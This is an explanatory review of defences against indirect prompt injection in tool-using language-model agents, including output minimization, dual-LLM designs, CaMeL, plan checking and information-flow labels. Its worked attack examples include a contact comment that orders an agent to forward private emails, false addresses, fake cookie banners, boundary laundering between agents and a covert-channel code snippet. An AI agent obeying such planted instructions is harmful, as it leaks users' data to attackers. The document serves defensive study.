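# Returning less tool output to language-model agents: effects on prompt injection, data leakage and accuracy

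## How tool results reach a model, and the ways to return less

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, such as a mailbox search or a database query, and act on what they return. The data a tool returns is called the tool result. Normally the whole result goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next step. Tools often return much more than the task needs, and the surplus can include an attacker's instructions, someone's private details or irrelevant text. Output minimization means returning to the model only the part of a tool result that the task needs. However, it will sometimes remove information the agent needed.

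### The agent loop

A user might ask an agent to email Thursday's agenda to a colleague named Dana. The agent has two tools, one for looking up contacts and one for sending email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that handles such a request. The application, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model then produces text, and the application can tell from its structure whether it is a reply to the user or a request to call a tool. Here, it is a request to look up Dana.

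The model cannot run anything itself. The application runs the lookup, appends the result to the conversation history under the label "tool", turns the entire history into a single string and feeds it back to the model. The model then requests a call to the email tool, with Dana's address as an argument. The application sends the email, appends the confirmation and passes the history back again. The model writes a closing message to the user, which ends the loop.

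Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put the same process into a formula. If $T$ is the user's task, $C_i$ a tool call and $O_i$ its result, the model $M$ produces the next call from everything so far:

$$C_{t+1} = M(T, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O_t))$$

Each tool result, however long, stays in the model's input at every later step unless the application removes it. Output minimization applies a function $P$ to each result $O_t$ before it enters the history, so the model receives $P(O_t)$ instead.

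Yu and colleagues use a contact lookup to show how much work $P$ might have to do. To send an email, an agent needs the recipient's email address, but the lookup also returns a mobile number, a postal address, a description and comments. Suppose an attacker can write in the comments field of Dana's record and adds an instruction to forward the ten latest messages in the inbox to an outside address before writing to her.

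### Why a comment can act as a command

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which work because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such boundary. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from information. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to rely more on ordinary code that constrains the system's actions than on keeping malicious content away from the model. That advice counts against some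 forms of output minimization more than others. A second model that looks for the relevant part is also vulnerable to prompt injection, whereas code that drops the comment field behaves the same way every time.

The "tool" label in the history is supposed to separate data from instructions, because developers train models to treat text under that label as information. To test this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect which label a passage carried from a model's internal activations. The training used identical text under different labels, so the classifiers could not rely on style. When text written in the style of a user appeared under the tool label, the classifiers still mostly identified it as user text. The more strongly they identified an injected command as user text, the more often the attack worked. *ASIDE* (2025)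 tries to build the separation into the model's architecture by rotating the vectors that represent data, so that the same word has a different representation in data than in an instruction.

Training has nevertheless made current models much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. In the tool-use scenarios, the attack text sat in ordinary fields of tool results, such as "message" or "review", much like Dana's comment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark built from such competitions. Attackers with 15 tries each succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.0% in tool use.

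A stronger automated attacker, tuned on the same 40 coding scenarios used for the test, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts. All of those successes came through an older model that takes over when a safety classifier diverts a request from Fable 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring about Fable 5.1, but the older model may still answer a user's request. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of attacks arriving through content such as emails, files and tool responses.

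### Three harms from one record

The planted comment is an indirect prompt injection, meaning that an attacker has put instructions in data an agent will read, so that the agent acts on the attacker's behalf. The attacker doesn't interact with the agent directly and need not know who will use it. Any agent that looks up Dana and receives the full record is exposed. If the attack works, the agent's next tool call forwards ten private messages. The agent may still send the agenda afterwards, so the user sees a finished task. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the context controls whatever the model does next, including its tool calls.

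Dana's phone number and home address pose a different risk. The agent doesn't need them to send an agenda, but they stay in the context for the rest of the conversation, and an attacker who hijacks the agent at a later step can ask for them. They can also leak without an attacker. The model might add the phone number to the email as a helpful detail, and the email might go to twelve people. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

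Extra output can also cause mistakes. A harmless comment might mention the address Dana used until March, leaving the model with two addresses to choose between. But the comment might instead say that Dana is on leave and her deputy is handling the meeting, which is information the model needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether extra output hurts or helps overall.

Returning only the email address would exclude the planted instruction, the private details and the outdated address in one step. Narrower remedies exclude only some of this material. For example, a detector that deletes the instruction leaves the home address in place, and a redaction tool that masks phone numbers lets the instruction through.

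### Ways to return less

The methods differ in who or what decides what the task needs, and in whether that decider reads the untrusted text. If it never reads the comment, the comment can't mislead it, but it also can't take into account that Dana is on leave. In the table, the planner is the model that chooses which tools to call. A quarantined model has no tools, and it reads untrusted data and returns an extract or an answer.

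| Method | What the agent receives in the example | Who decides what the task needs | Does that decider read the untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields at the source | The email address | The tool's developer, or the agent when it names fields in its call | No |
| Fixed schema with format checks | A value shaped like an email address | The developer or the agent, before the call | No; code checks the text against a pattern |
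| Extraction by a model | Whatever the extracting model picks out | The agent can state the need in advance, but the extracting model judges what meets it | Yes |
| File or variable name in place of the content | A name standing for the record | The developer, who sets the rule that withholds the content | No, unless the agent later opens it |
| Quarantined model that answers questions | An answer, or a name standing for the answer | The planner, which writes the question | The planner does not; the quarantined model does |

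The simplest method is to cut fields at the source. If the lookup accepts a list of fields and returns only those, the comment never leaves the database. This suits records with well-separated fields, but the tool must already work this way or be possible to change. It does little for a user who wants a summary of an email, because the task needs the free text.

A schema fixes the form of the permitted answer. Yu and colleagues' examples are a date written as year, month and day, an age between 0 and 120, and an email address that follows the usual pattern. The planted comment fails any of these checks. Looser fields leave more room for an attack. One proposal that Willison discusses would let a coding agent see outside software only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even that is safe, and suggested that an attacker might choose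 the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

When a result is a web page or a long message, there may be no fields to cut, so something has to read the text to find the relevant part. In Yu and colleagues' method, the agent states the data, format and value limits it expects before the call, and a model then extracts what fits. Malicious text in the result can't influence a request made in advance, but it can still influence the extraction, so checking the extracted value with ordinary code is a useful second barrier.

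Costa and colleagues describe a planner that lets the model use tool results without reading them. The application stores each result in memory and puts only a variable name into the history. When the model later passes that name to the email tool, the application substitutes the stored value. In the contact example, the stored value would be Dana's whole record, so the application also needs a way to extract the address, such as a lookup that returns only the address. Saving the result to a file works similarly. The agent is told where the file is, and the protection lasts until the agent opens it.

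For some tasks, the planner needs to see the contents of tool results, not only their names. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent when different contents would require different tool calls or a different reply. In their example, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, and the planner cannot choose a tool until it knows what the tasks are.

In the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model reads hidden content so that the planner can use it without seeing it. The planner requests the email address in the record. The quarantined model reads the whole record, including the planted comment, and returns an address, which is either stored in another variable or passed to the planner after a format check. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send messages even if the comment takes it over, but it can still return a false answer. If the attacker writes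 in the comment that Dana's address has changed and gives their own, the model could return that address. It would pass the format check, and the agenda would go to the attacker.

Every method in the table shares this last weakness. An attacker who can edit the email field itself defeats them all, because the task needs that field and it now holds the wrong address. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with isolating a planner from tool results: if one hotel listing contains text that gets it recommended every time, the attacker has succeeded without changing any tool call. Returning less protects the control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order) better than the data flow (which values go into those calls).

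### AgentDojo and its measures

Much of the security evidence comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published with that paper. It simulates four settings with 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in the chat service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. In one Slack task, which is close to the contact example, the user asks the agent to invite a person whose email address is on her website, so the agent needs one address from a page that somebody else controls.

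Each setting also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a larger set of over 900 pairs, so results from different years may not rest on the same cases. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailboxes and accounts for the results. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judging model too.

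They define three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without adversarial side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

In the contact example, an agent that forwards the ten messages and then sends Dana her agenda counts as both an attack success and a failure of utility under attack. An agent that stops as soon as it meets anything suspicious can have an attack success rate of zero without completing any task, so that rate means little without the utility figures.

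Attacks may succeed more often when attackers control more of the text that tools return. In the first round of results, attacks against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, far above the average. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that one reason is the large share of tool output that attackers control there. The settings also differ in other ways, so this is weak support for output minimization.

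AgentDojo checks only the agent's answer and changes in the simulated environment, so it doesn't penalise a filter for leaving an unused phone number in the context. A filter can also score well because the benchmark's attacks are old. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that rely on prompting. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% with adaptive attacks refined against each defence. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. On AgentDyn, a filter that strips every instruction from tool results would score well against attacks but would also remove instructions the agent needs to complete the user's task.

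### What each kind of evidence can show

Design arguments and formal models can rule out a whole class of attacks, however an attacker words them. For the contact lookup, a proof might show that nothing in the comment can change which tool the agent calls next, but it can't show how often Dana gets her agenda. The proof also depends on its stated assumptions. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

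Security benchmarks supply such rates for a particular model, set of tasks and set of attacks. A rate measured with fixed attacks is a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. Competition rates can instead be higher than those seen in practice. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound on the success of single-turn attacks, not as the frequency to expect in practice.

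Privacy measurements count the sensitive items that enter the model's context and those that leave it. A home address in the context is an exposure, and it becomes a leak when the agent writes it into a message, so one count can change without the other. Accuracy experiments hold the task constant and vary how much tool output the model sees, usually with no attacker. This makes them the best test of whether extra output causes mistakes and how often cutting output removes something the task needed.

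Reports from deployed systems can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes how the data travelled. They rarely give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many contact lookups went without a failure.

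## Designs in which the planning model never reads tool results

Several designs give the planner only variable names and leave the contents of tool results to a quarantined model, so the planner cannot follow instructions in those results. This is the strictest form of output minimization. It protects the agent's choice of tools very well, but the values passed to those tools need further safeguards.

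### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant made of a planner, a quarantined model and an ordinary program called the controller. The controller runs the tools, stores what they return and passes text to the models.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller carries out the instruction and returns only the variable name. The planner then outputs a call to the quarantined model with a prompt to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and returns that name to the planner. The planner, which has seen only the user's request and the two variable names, then writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the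 name with the summary on the user's screen.

Willison treats all output from the quarantined model as contaminated, even after other models have processed it, because a summary can still contain an injection.

The one exception is when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the planner, which recovers some of what the planner loses by not reading tool results. In the earlier contact example, the planner could ask whether Dana's record mentions leave, and a "yes" would let it look up her deputy. An attacker could still change a "no" to a "yes", but couldn't pass their own text to the planner.

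Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also reads what the quarantined model writes. A summary could include an image whose web address contains private data, and displaying the image would send that data to the attacker. Willison would therefore allow links and images only from approved sites. The pattern has no defence against a summary that persuades the user to copy an encoded string into a website.

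### Other patterns, and what context minimization removes

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including this one. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Willison's post of the same title reviews the paper.

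| Pattern | How it works | What text planted in a tool result can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, because no model reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no; code or another model combines the answers | Make the system misjudge the document that contains it |
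| Dual LLM | The planner handles variable names and a quarantined model reads the contents | Corrupt the stored values |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply, because the model still reads tool results |

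Context minimization removes the user's prompt from the context, whereas output minimization removes parts of tool results. In the paper's example, a customer asks a sales chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's prompt, so the model writes its reply from the query and the offers it returned. This protects the company from its own users, but it would not help with a malicious comment in Dana's record, because the comment arrives in the database result, which stays in the context.

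A fixed plan offers less protection if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to using only `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files. The plan fixes the commands, but the model fills in their arguments after reading untrusted text, so a planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

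How much usefulness an agent loses under these patterns depends on the task. According to the paper, an email and calendar assistant should lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. A database assistant loses more, because a planner that can't see query results can't judge whether they answer the question or whether it should try another query.

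### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL keeps the two models of the dual-LLM pattern, but its planner writes the whole plan as a program, and the system tracks where each value in the program came from.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the messages of a chat channel. The planner writes three lines:

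```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The planner writes code from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone, in a restricted form of Python that leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops. The code must handle results the planner will never see, so the tool descriptions must state the form of those results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this information to the tool descriptions in their benchmarks before CaMeL agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

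An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The first line calls the channel tool and stores the result as `messages`. The second sends the messages, the question and the required type, `EmailAddress`, to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `email`. The planner receives neither the messages nor the address.

The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's sources and who may read it. A calendar event's permitted readers, for example, might be the user and the invitees. The event's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. Tags pass from a value to anything the program computes from it, so `email` inherits the untrusted source of `messages`. The text "Meeting at 3pm" is part of the plan itself and counts as trusted.

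Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The policy returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. One policy in the AgentDojo banking tasks denies a password change unless the new password came from the user. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an email policy that allows messages to trusted recipients and asks the user about any other recipient.

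This arrangement also reduces exposure of private data. The planner has to be a capable model and will often run in the cloud, but the company hosting it receives only the user's request. Extracting an address from a message is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own machine. That benefit disappears if the quarantined model also runs in the cloud.

### False values in valid fields

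The false-address attack that diverted Dana's agenda would also work on this plan. If an attacker posts their own address in the channel as Bob's new one, the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it and sends the message to the attacker.

The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, gives a more damaging example than a message about a 3pm meeting. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own, and the agent will send them the document. They can also change the document's name. The dual-LLM pattern does not prevent this, which is the main reason CaMeL adds tags and policies.

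A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source would stop the theft. It would also stop the agent from writing to the real Bob, because his address comes from the same notes and the source tag can't show whether an address is correct. The designer can keep a list of known addresses or have the system ask the user. Asking works only if people read the question, and Willison worries that users who face constant requests for approval will start agreeing to everything.

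A policy based on permitted readers can do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it. If Bob already has access to the document, this rule allows emailing it to him but not to the attacker. If nobody has shared the document with him yet, the rule blocks both emails.

Neither kind of policy helps much when the false value is something the user reads or acts on, such as a wrong meeting time or a slanted summary, because the policy may well allow the value to reach its destination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model drafting a reply could also include instructions aimed at the user's co-workers, or hide sensitive data in invisible characters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the worst case by letting the attacker choose the quarantined model's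 answer as any function of its input, including any secrets. It is therefore safer to give the quarantined model only the text it needs for each question. In CaMeL, an answer based on a secret also inherits the secret's reader tag, so a policy may be able to stop the answer from leaking.

### Steering a plan with branches

A plan that allows for different circumstances contains branches, and a false value can determine which one runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. Its plans averaged about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with about 4 and 5 for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo.

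In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already includes a step to find and dismiss any cookie banner, so the program queries the quarantined model for the place to click. The model returns the advertisement's position, and the agent, still following its plan, clicks there and opens the attacker's site.

Policies are hard to write for such agents. A policy can check the recipient of a `send_email` call, but a click at a pair of screen coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues tried redundant checks instead. One compares the quarantined model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and another asks a second vision model whether the answer makes sense. These checks make an attack harder but don't rule it out. The researchers built attacks against each, including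 small changes to an advertisement's pixels that made the quarantined model return convincing reasoning along with the attacker's coordinates.

Branches also expose a gap in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a version of a classic example from computer security, which works roughly like this:

```python
rich = True
low = True
if balance > threshold:
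    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block the email if it depended directly on the balance. Here, a high balance sets `low` to false, and the interpreter tags `low` as secret. The next branch doesn't run, so `rich` keeps its original value and public tag, because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only in the branch that runs. The last test therefore uses a value tagged public, and CaMeL allows the email. With a low balance, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the attacker learns whether the balance is above or below the threshold.

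The gap seems hard to exploit through tool results alone, because an attacker who can't influence the planner would need it to write a program of this shape by chance. Garby and colleagues found another problem outside the interpreter, in the ordinary retry loop that CaMeL runs inside, which has no tracking. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. An attacker who can make the loop repeat the test with variations can recover the whole secret. One of Dongol's small test agents, which has CaMeL-style tags and a branching plan, also leaks information through its choice of branch. There is no proof that CaMeL's own tracking catches every flow.

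### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. A program might therefore make many tool and model calls investigating a security alert before a policy blocks its last step. Checks on single calls also cannot naturally express rules about the whole run, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed to the response team".

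CaMeLoT, the system Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It converts the code into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. It marks each state with the tool the program calls there, the tools it has already called and whether each argument is tainted. A model checker then tests every possible path through the machine against a set of rules.

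The rules are in a temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until". For the plan that messages Bob, one rule is:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_direct\_message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted})$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "in every state", so the rule requires that whenever the program sends a direct message, the recipient must come from a trusted source. The plan fails because the recipient in its third line is an address that the quarantined model extracted, which CaMeLoT always treats as tainted. The checker returns a counterexample, a path that leads to the forbidden state. CaMeLoT turns this into a plain-language explanation and prompts the planner for a new program, repeating this until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

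The planner could satisfy the rule if the user had typed Bob's address into the request. If the address appears only in the channel, rewriting the program can't make it trusted, so the user has to supply it or accept a looser rule. CaMeLoT finds the problem earlier than CaMeL, but neither can tell Bob's real address from a false one.

Other rules concern order and completion. In a simulated security team, an agent must confirm that a computer is affected before isolating it from the network:

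$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{call\_isolate\_host}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{confirm\_host\_called}]$$

Under this rule, the agent can't isolate the computer on any path until it has called the confirmation tool. Another rule requires the isolation to happen eventually, so a plan that skips it also fails. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules of this kind and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that blocked an untrusted network address. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows that the two systems cover different things but is little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

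Temporal rules could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeLoT leaves reader checks to CaMeL. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the 75 AgentDojo tasks where the planner's program wasn't simply wrong. The test included no attacks, so it doesn't measure security.

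When CaMeLoT can't determine in advance whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as tainted. It also ignores the conditions on loops and branches and assumes any path might occur. Both choices make it less likely to miss a violation of the rules it checks, but they also cause it to reject some safe plans.

The planner has read no untrusted data at this stage, so many of the problems CaMeLoT catches are ordinary mistakes. In one test, the user was in a hurry and asked the agent to skip the approval step, and the planner complied. A plan can also obey every security rule without doing what the user asked. To catch this, CaMeLoT can have a model derive further rules from the request. The model fills in templates such as "this action must happen" or "this action must come before that one", and ordinary code translates them into logic. On 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the model identified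 exactly the state-changing actions the task required.

### When secure agents are insecure together

All of this assumes one agent with one user. In many systems, an agent can call other agents as tools, and each called agent treats the caller as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another, even if every agent runs CaMeL.

One demonstration has an Orchestrator, a Notification Agent that can send email and Slack messages, and an agent that queries a database. A user asks the Orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

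The database agent runs its query and returns the result, which neither its own planner nor the Orchestrator's planner reads. The Orchestrator's program passes the result to a quarantined model for a summary, then calls the Notification Agent with a request to send Julie that summary. The text of the request now contains the summary, including the planted instruction. The Notification Agent treats this text as the user's request, so its planner reads all of it and writes a program that sends a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

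Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They ran the agents without data-flow policies, but a policy on the sources of email addresses would probably not have stopped the attack, since the Notification Agent treated the attacker's address as part of its user's request.

Securing each agent still helps against some attacks. In a different set-up, an attack used public data to try to make a database agent open a private database. The attack had to hijack the database agent itself, and it failed in all five trials. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks on individually secured agents succeeded about 0.2% of the time, and every success involved boundary laundering.

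They also prove a more general result about control-flow integrity, which by their definition a system has if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The proof covers systems in which agents form a tree, with each agent taking requests from one parent. It assumes that some instruction will make an agent call a tool and return the result, and that some instruction will make it pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. Under these assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

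The proof concerns an agent that can call the untrusted tool. If this agent has a child, some instruction will make it call the tool and write the result into a request to the child. If it has a parent, the parent can ask it for the tool's result and then write that result into a second request to the same agent. In both cases, untrusted data ends up in text that a planner reads as an instruction. The proof shows only that some user request can cause this, not that such requests are common. The system keeps control-flow integrity if each agent has it and no request between agents depends on a tool result.

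Multi-CaMeL, the fix that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, enforces this condition by giving each call between agents two separate channels:

```python
# Ordinary call: the summary is part of the request
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")

# multi-CaMeL: the summary travels separately
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie via Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
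)
```

The receiving planner reads `message` but not the contents of `variables`. Its program can fetch the summary by name at run time and pass it to the Slack tool. The interpreter rejects any call whose `message` depends on a tool result, so the protection doesn't rely on the parent's planner following the rule. Values in `variables` keep their source and reader tags, so a policy in one agent can still depend on where another agent got its data.

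With this separation, the whole system follows a plan determined by trusted information. No attack succeeded in the benchmark, though the number of completed tasks fell modestly further. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan runs. For example, a parent's program might send one request if a tool returns "urgent" and another if it doesn't, so an attacker who controls the tool's result can choose which request is sent. A false summary would also still reach Julie.

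Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's handling of branches, so a value that depends on a tool result could still reach `message` without a tag. It avoids the leak through the retry loop because it doesn't retry failed programs.

The guarantee covers only trees of agents that start each task afresh. An agent that remembers earlier conversations might carry untrusted text from one task into the next. Agents that share a message queue or memory may have no clear boundary between requests and data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) discusses a harder case, in which agents collude and hide their coordination in messages that look harmless. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels keep untrusted data out of a planner's instructions, but they don't address planners that already work for the attacker.

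## Formal models of information flow in agents

CaMeL's tags and policies are a version of information-flow control, a method developed decades before language models. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, applies those labels to anything a program computes from the data, and checks them before the program acts. An agent application can also use the labels to decide how much of a tool result to return. It can show the planner the parts whose labels don't restrict the planner's later actions and hide only the rest.

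### Labels and how to combine them

A secrecy label marks data as public or secret. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The result of a web search is public and untrusted, whereas a result from a company's internal database may be secret and trusted. Costa and colleagues arrange the four combinations by the direction in which data may flow:

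```
            untrusted, secret
             /             \
untrusted, public       trusted, secret
             \             /
             trusted, public
```

Data may flow only upwards. It may not flow between the two middle labels, because either move would drop a restriction.

For any two labels, there is a lowest label that lies at or above both. This is their join, and its symbol is $\sqcup$. An ordering in which every pair of labels has a join is a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice). When a program combines several inputs, the output gets the join of their labels. For a summary of a web page and an internal sales figure, the calculation is:

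$$(\text{untrusted, public}) \sqcup (\text{trusted, secret}) = (\text{untrusted, secret})$$

The summary might repeat an attacker's text from the web page and might reveal the sales figure, so it needs both restrictions.

"Secret" is too coarse for most offices, where some people may read a file and others may not. A label can list the permitted readers instead. Suppose Ana, Bob and Dana may read an agenda, and Bob, Dana and Eve may read a budget. Only people who may read both documents may read a message that draws on both:

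$$\{\text{Ana, Bob, Dana}\} \cap \{\text{Bob, Dana, Eve}\} = \{\text{Bob, Dana}\}$$

An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data. If Ana and Bob can edit the agenda, and Bob and Eve can edit the budget, any of the three could have influenced the message:

$$\{\text{Ana, Bob}\} \cup \{\text{Bob, Eve}\} = \{\text{Ana, Bob, Eve}\}$$

Both calculations are joins, because data becomes more restricted when it has fewer permitted readers or more possible writers. Some systems mix the two styles. *APPA* (2026) pairs a set of readers with a ranked level of trust, and combines two labels by intersecting their reader sets and taking the lower trust level.

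These models work only if the initial labels are right. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and public by default. They use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely since.

### How one result taints the whole context

In ordinary code, a program can track which variables go into which result. A language model reads its whole context at once, and there is no exact method for finding out which parts influenced its output. The cautious rule is to give the output the join of every label in the context. If $L_t$ is the context's label after the tool result $O_t$ arrives, then:

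$$L_t = L_{t-1} \sqcup \text{label}(O_t)$$

This label can rise but never fall, because a join never removes a restriction.

In the contact lookup, the context starts as trusted and public. Dana's record has a comments field that outsiders can edit and a private phone number, so the record as a whole is untrusted and secret. After the lookup, the context is also untrusted and secret, and every later tool call inherits that label, including the call that sends Dana her agenda. The untrusted label depends on who could have written the comment, so a harmless note that she prefers morning meetings taints the context as much as an attack would.

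### The two policies

Labels stop an action only if a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". In a call to a tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the decision to call the tool has label $\ell_f$ and each argument $a_i$ has label $\ell_i$.

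Trusted action allows the call only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted, whatever their secrecy:

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\text{trusted}, \_)$$

Permitted flow applies to tools that send data somewhere. If $S$ is the set of people who may read an argument and $R$ is the set of people who would receive it, the policy requires:

$$R \subseteq S$$

After the contact lookup, the trusted action policy blocks the email to Dana because the context is untrusted. The permitted flow policy allows the email only if Dana may read everything in the context, because each argument the model writes inherits the context's label.

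Permitted flow alone doesn't prevent hijacking, since a planted instruction could still make the agent send Dana the wrong document if she is allowed to read it. Trusted action alone lets a user send a secret document to an outsider, on the assumption that a request free of untrusted influence is intentional. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential calls and accept either policy for calls that send data out. Requiring both gives stronger protection, but the agent will then refuse some disclosures that the user wants.

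### How FIDES decides what to hide

A basic agent with these checks can soon do little. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of the taint by hiding data in variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does. However, it hides a field only if showing that field would raise the context's label.

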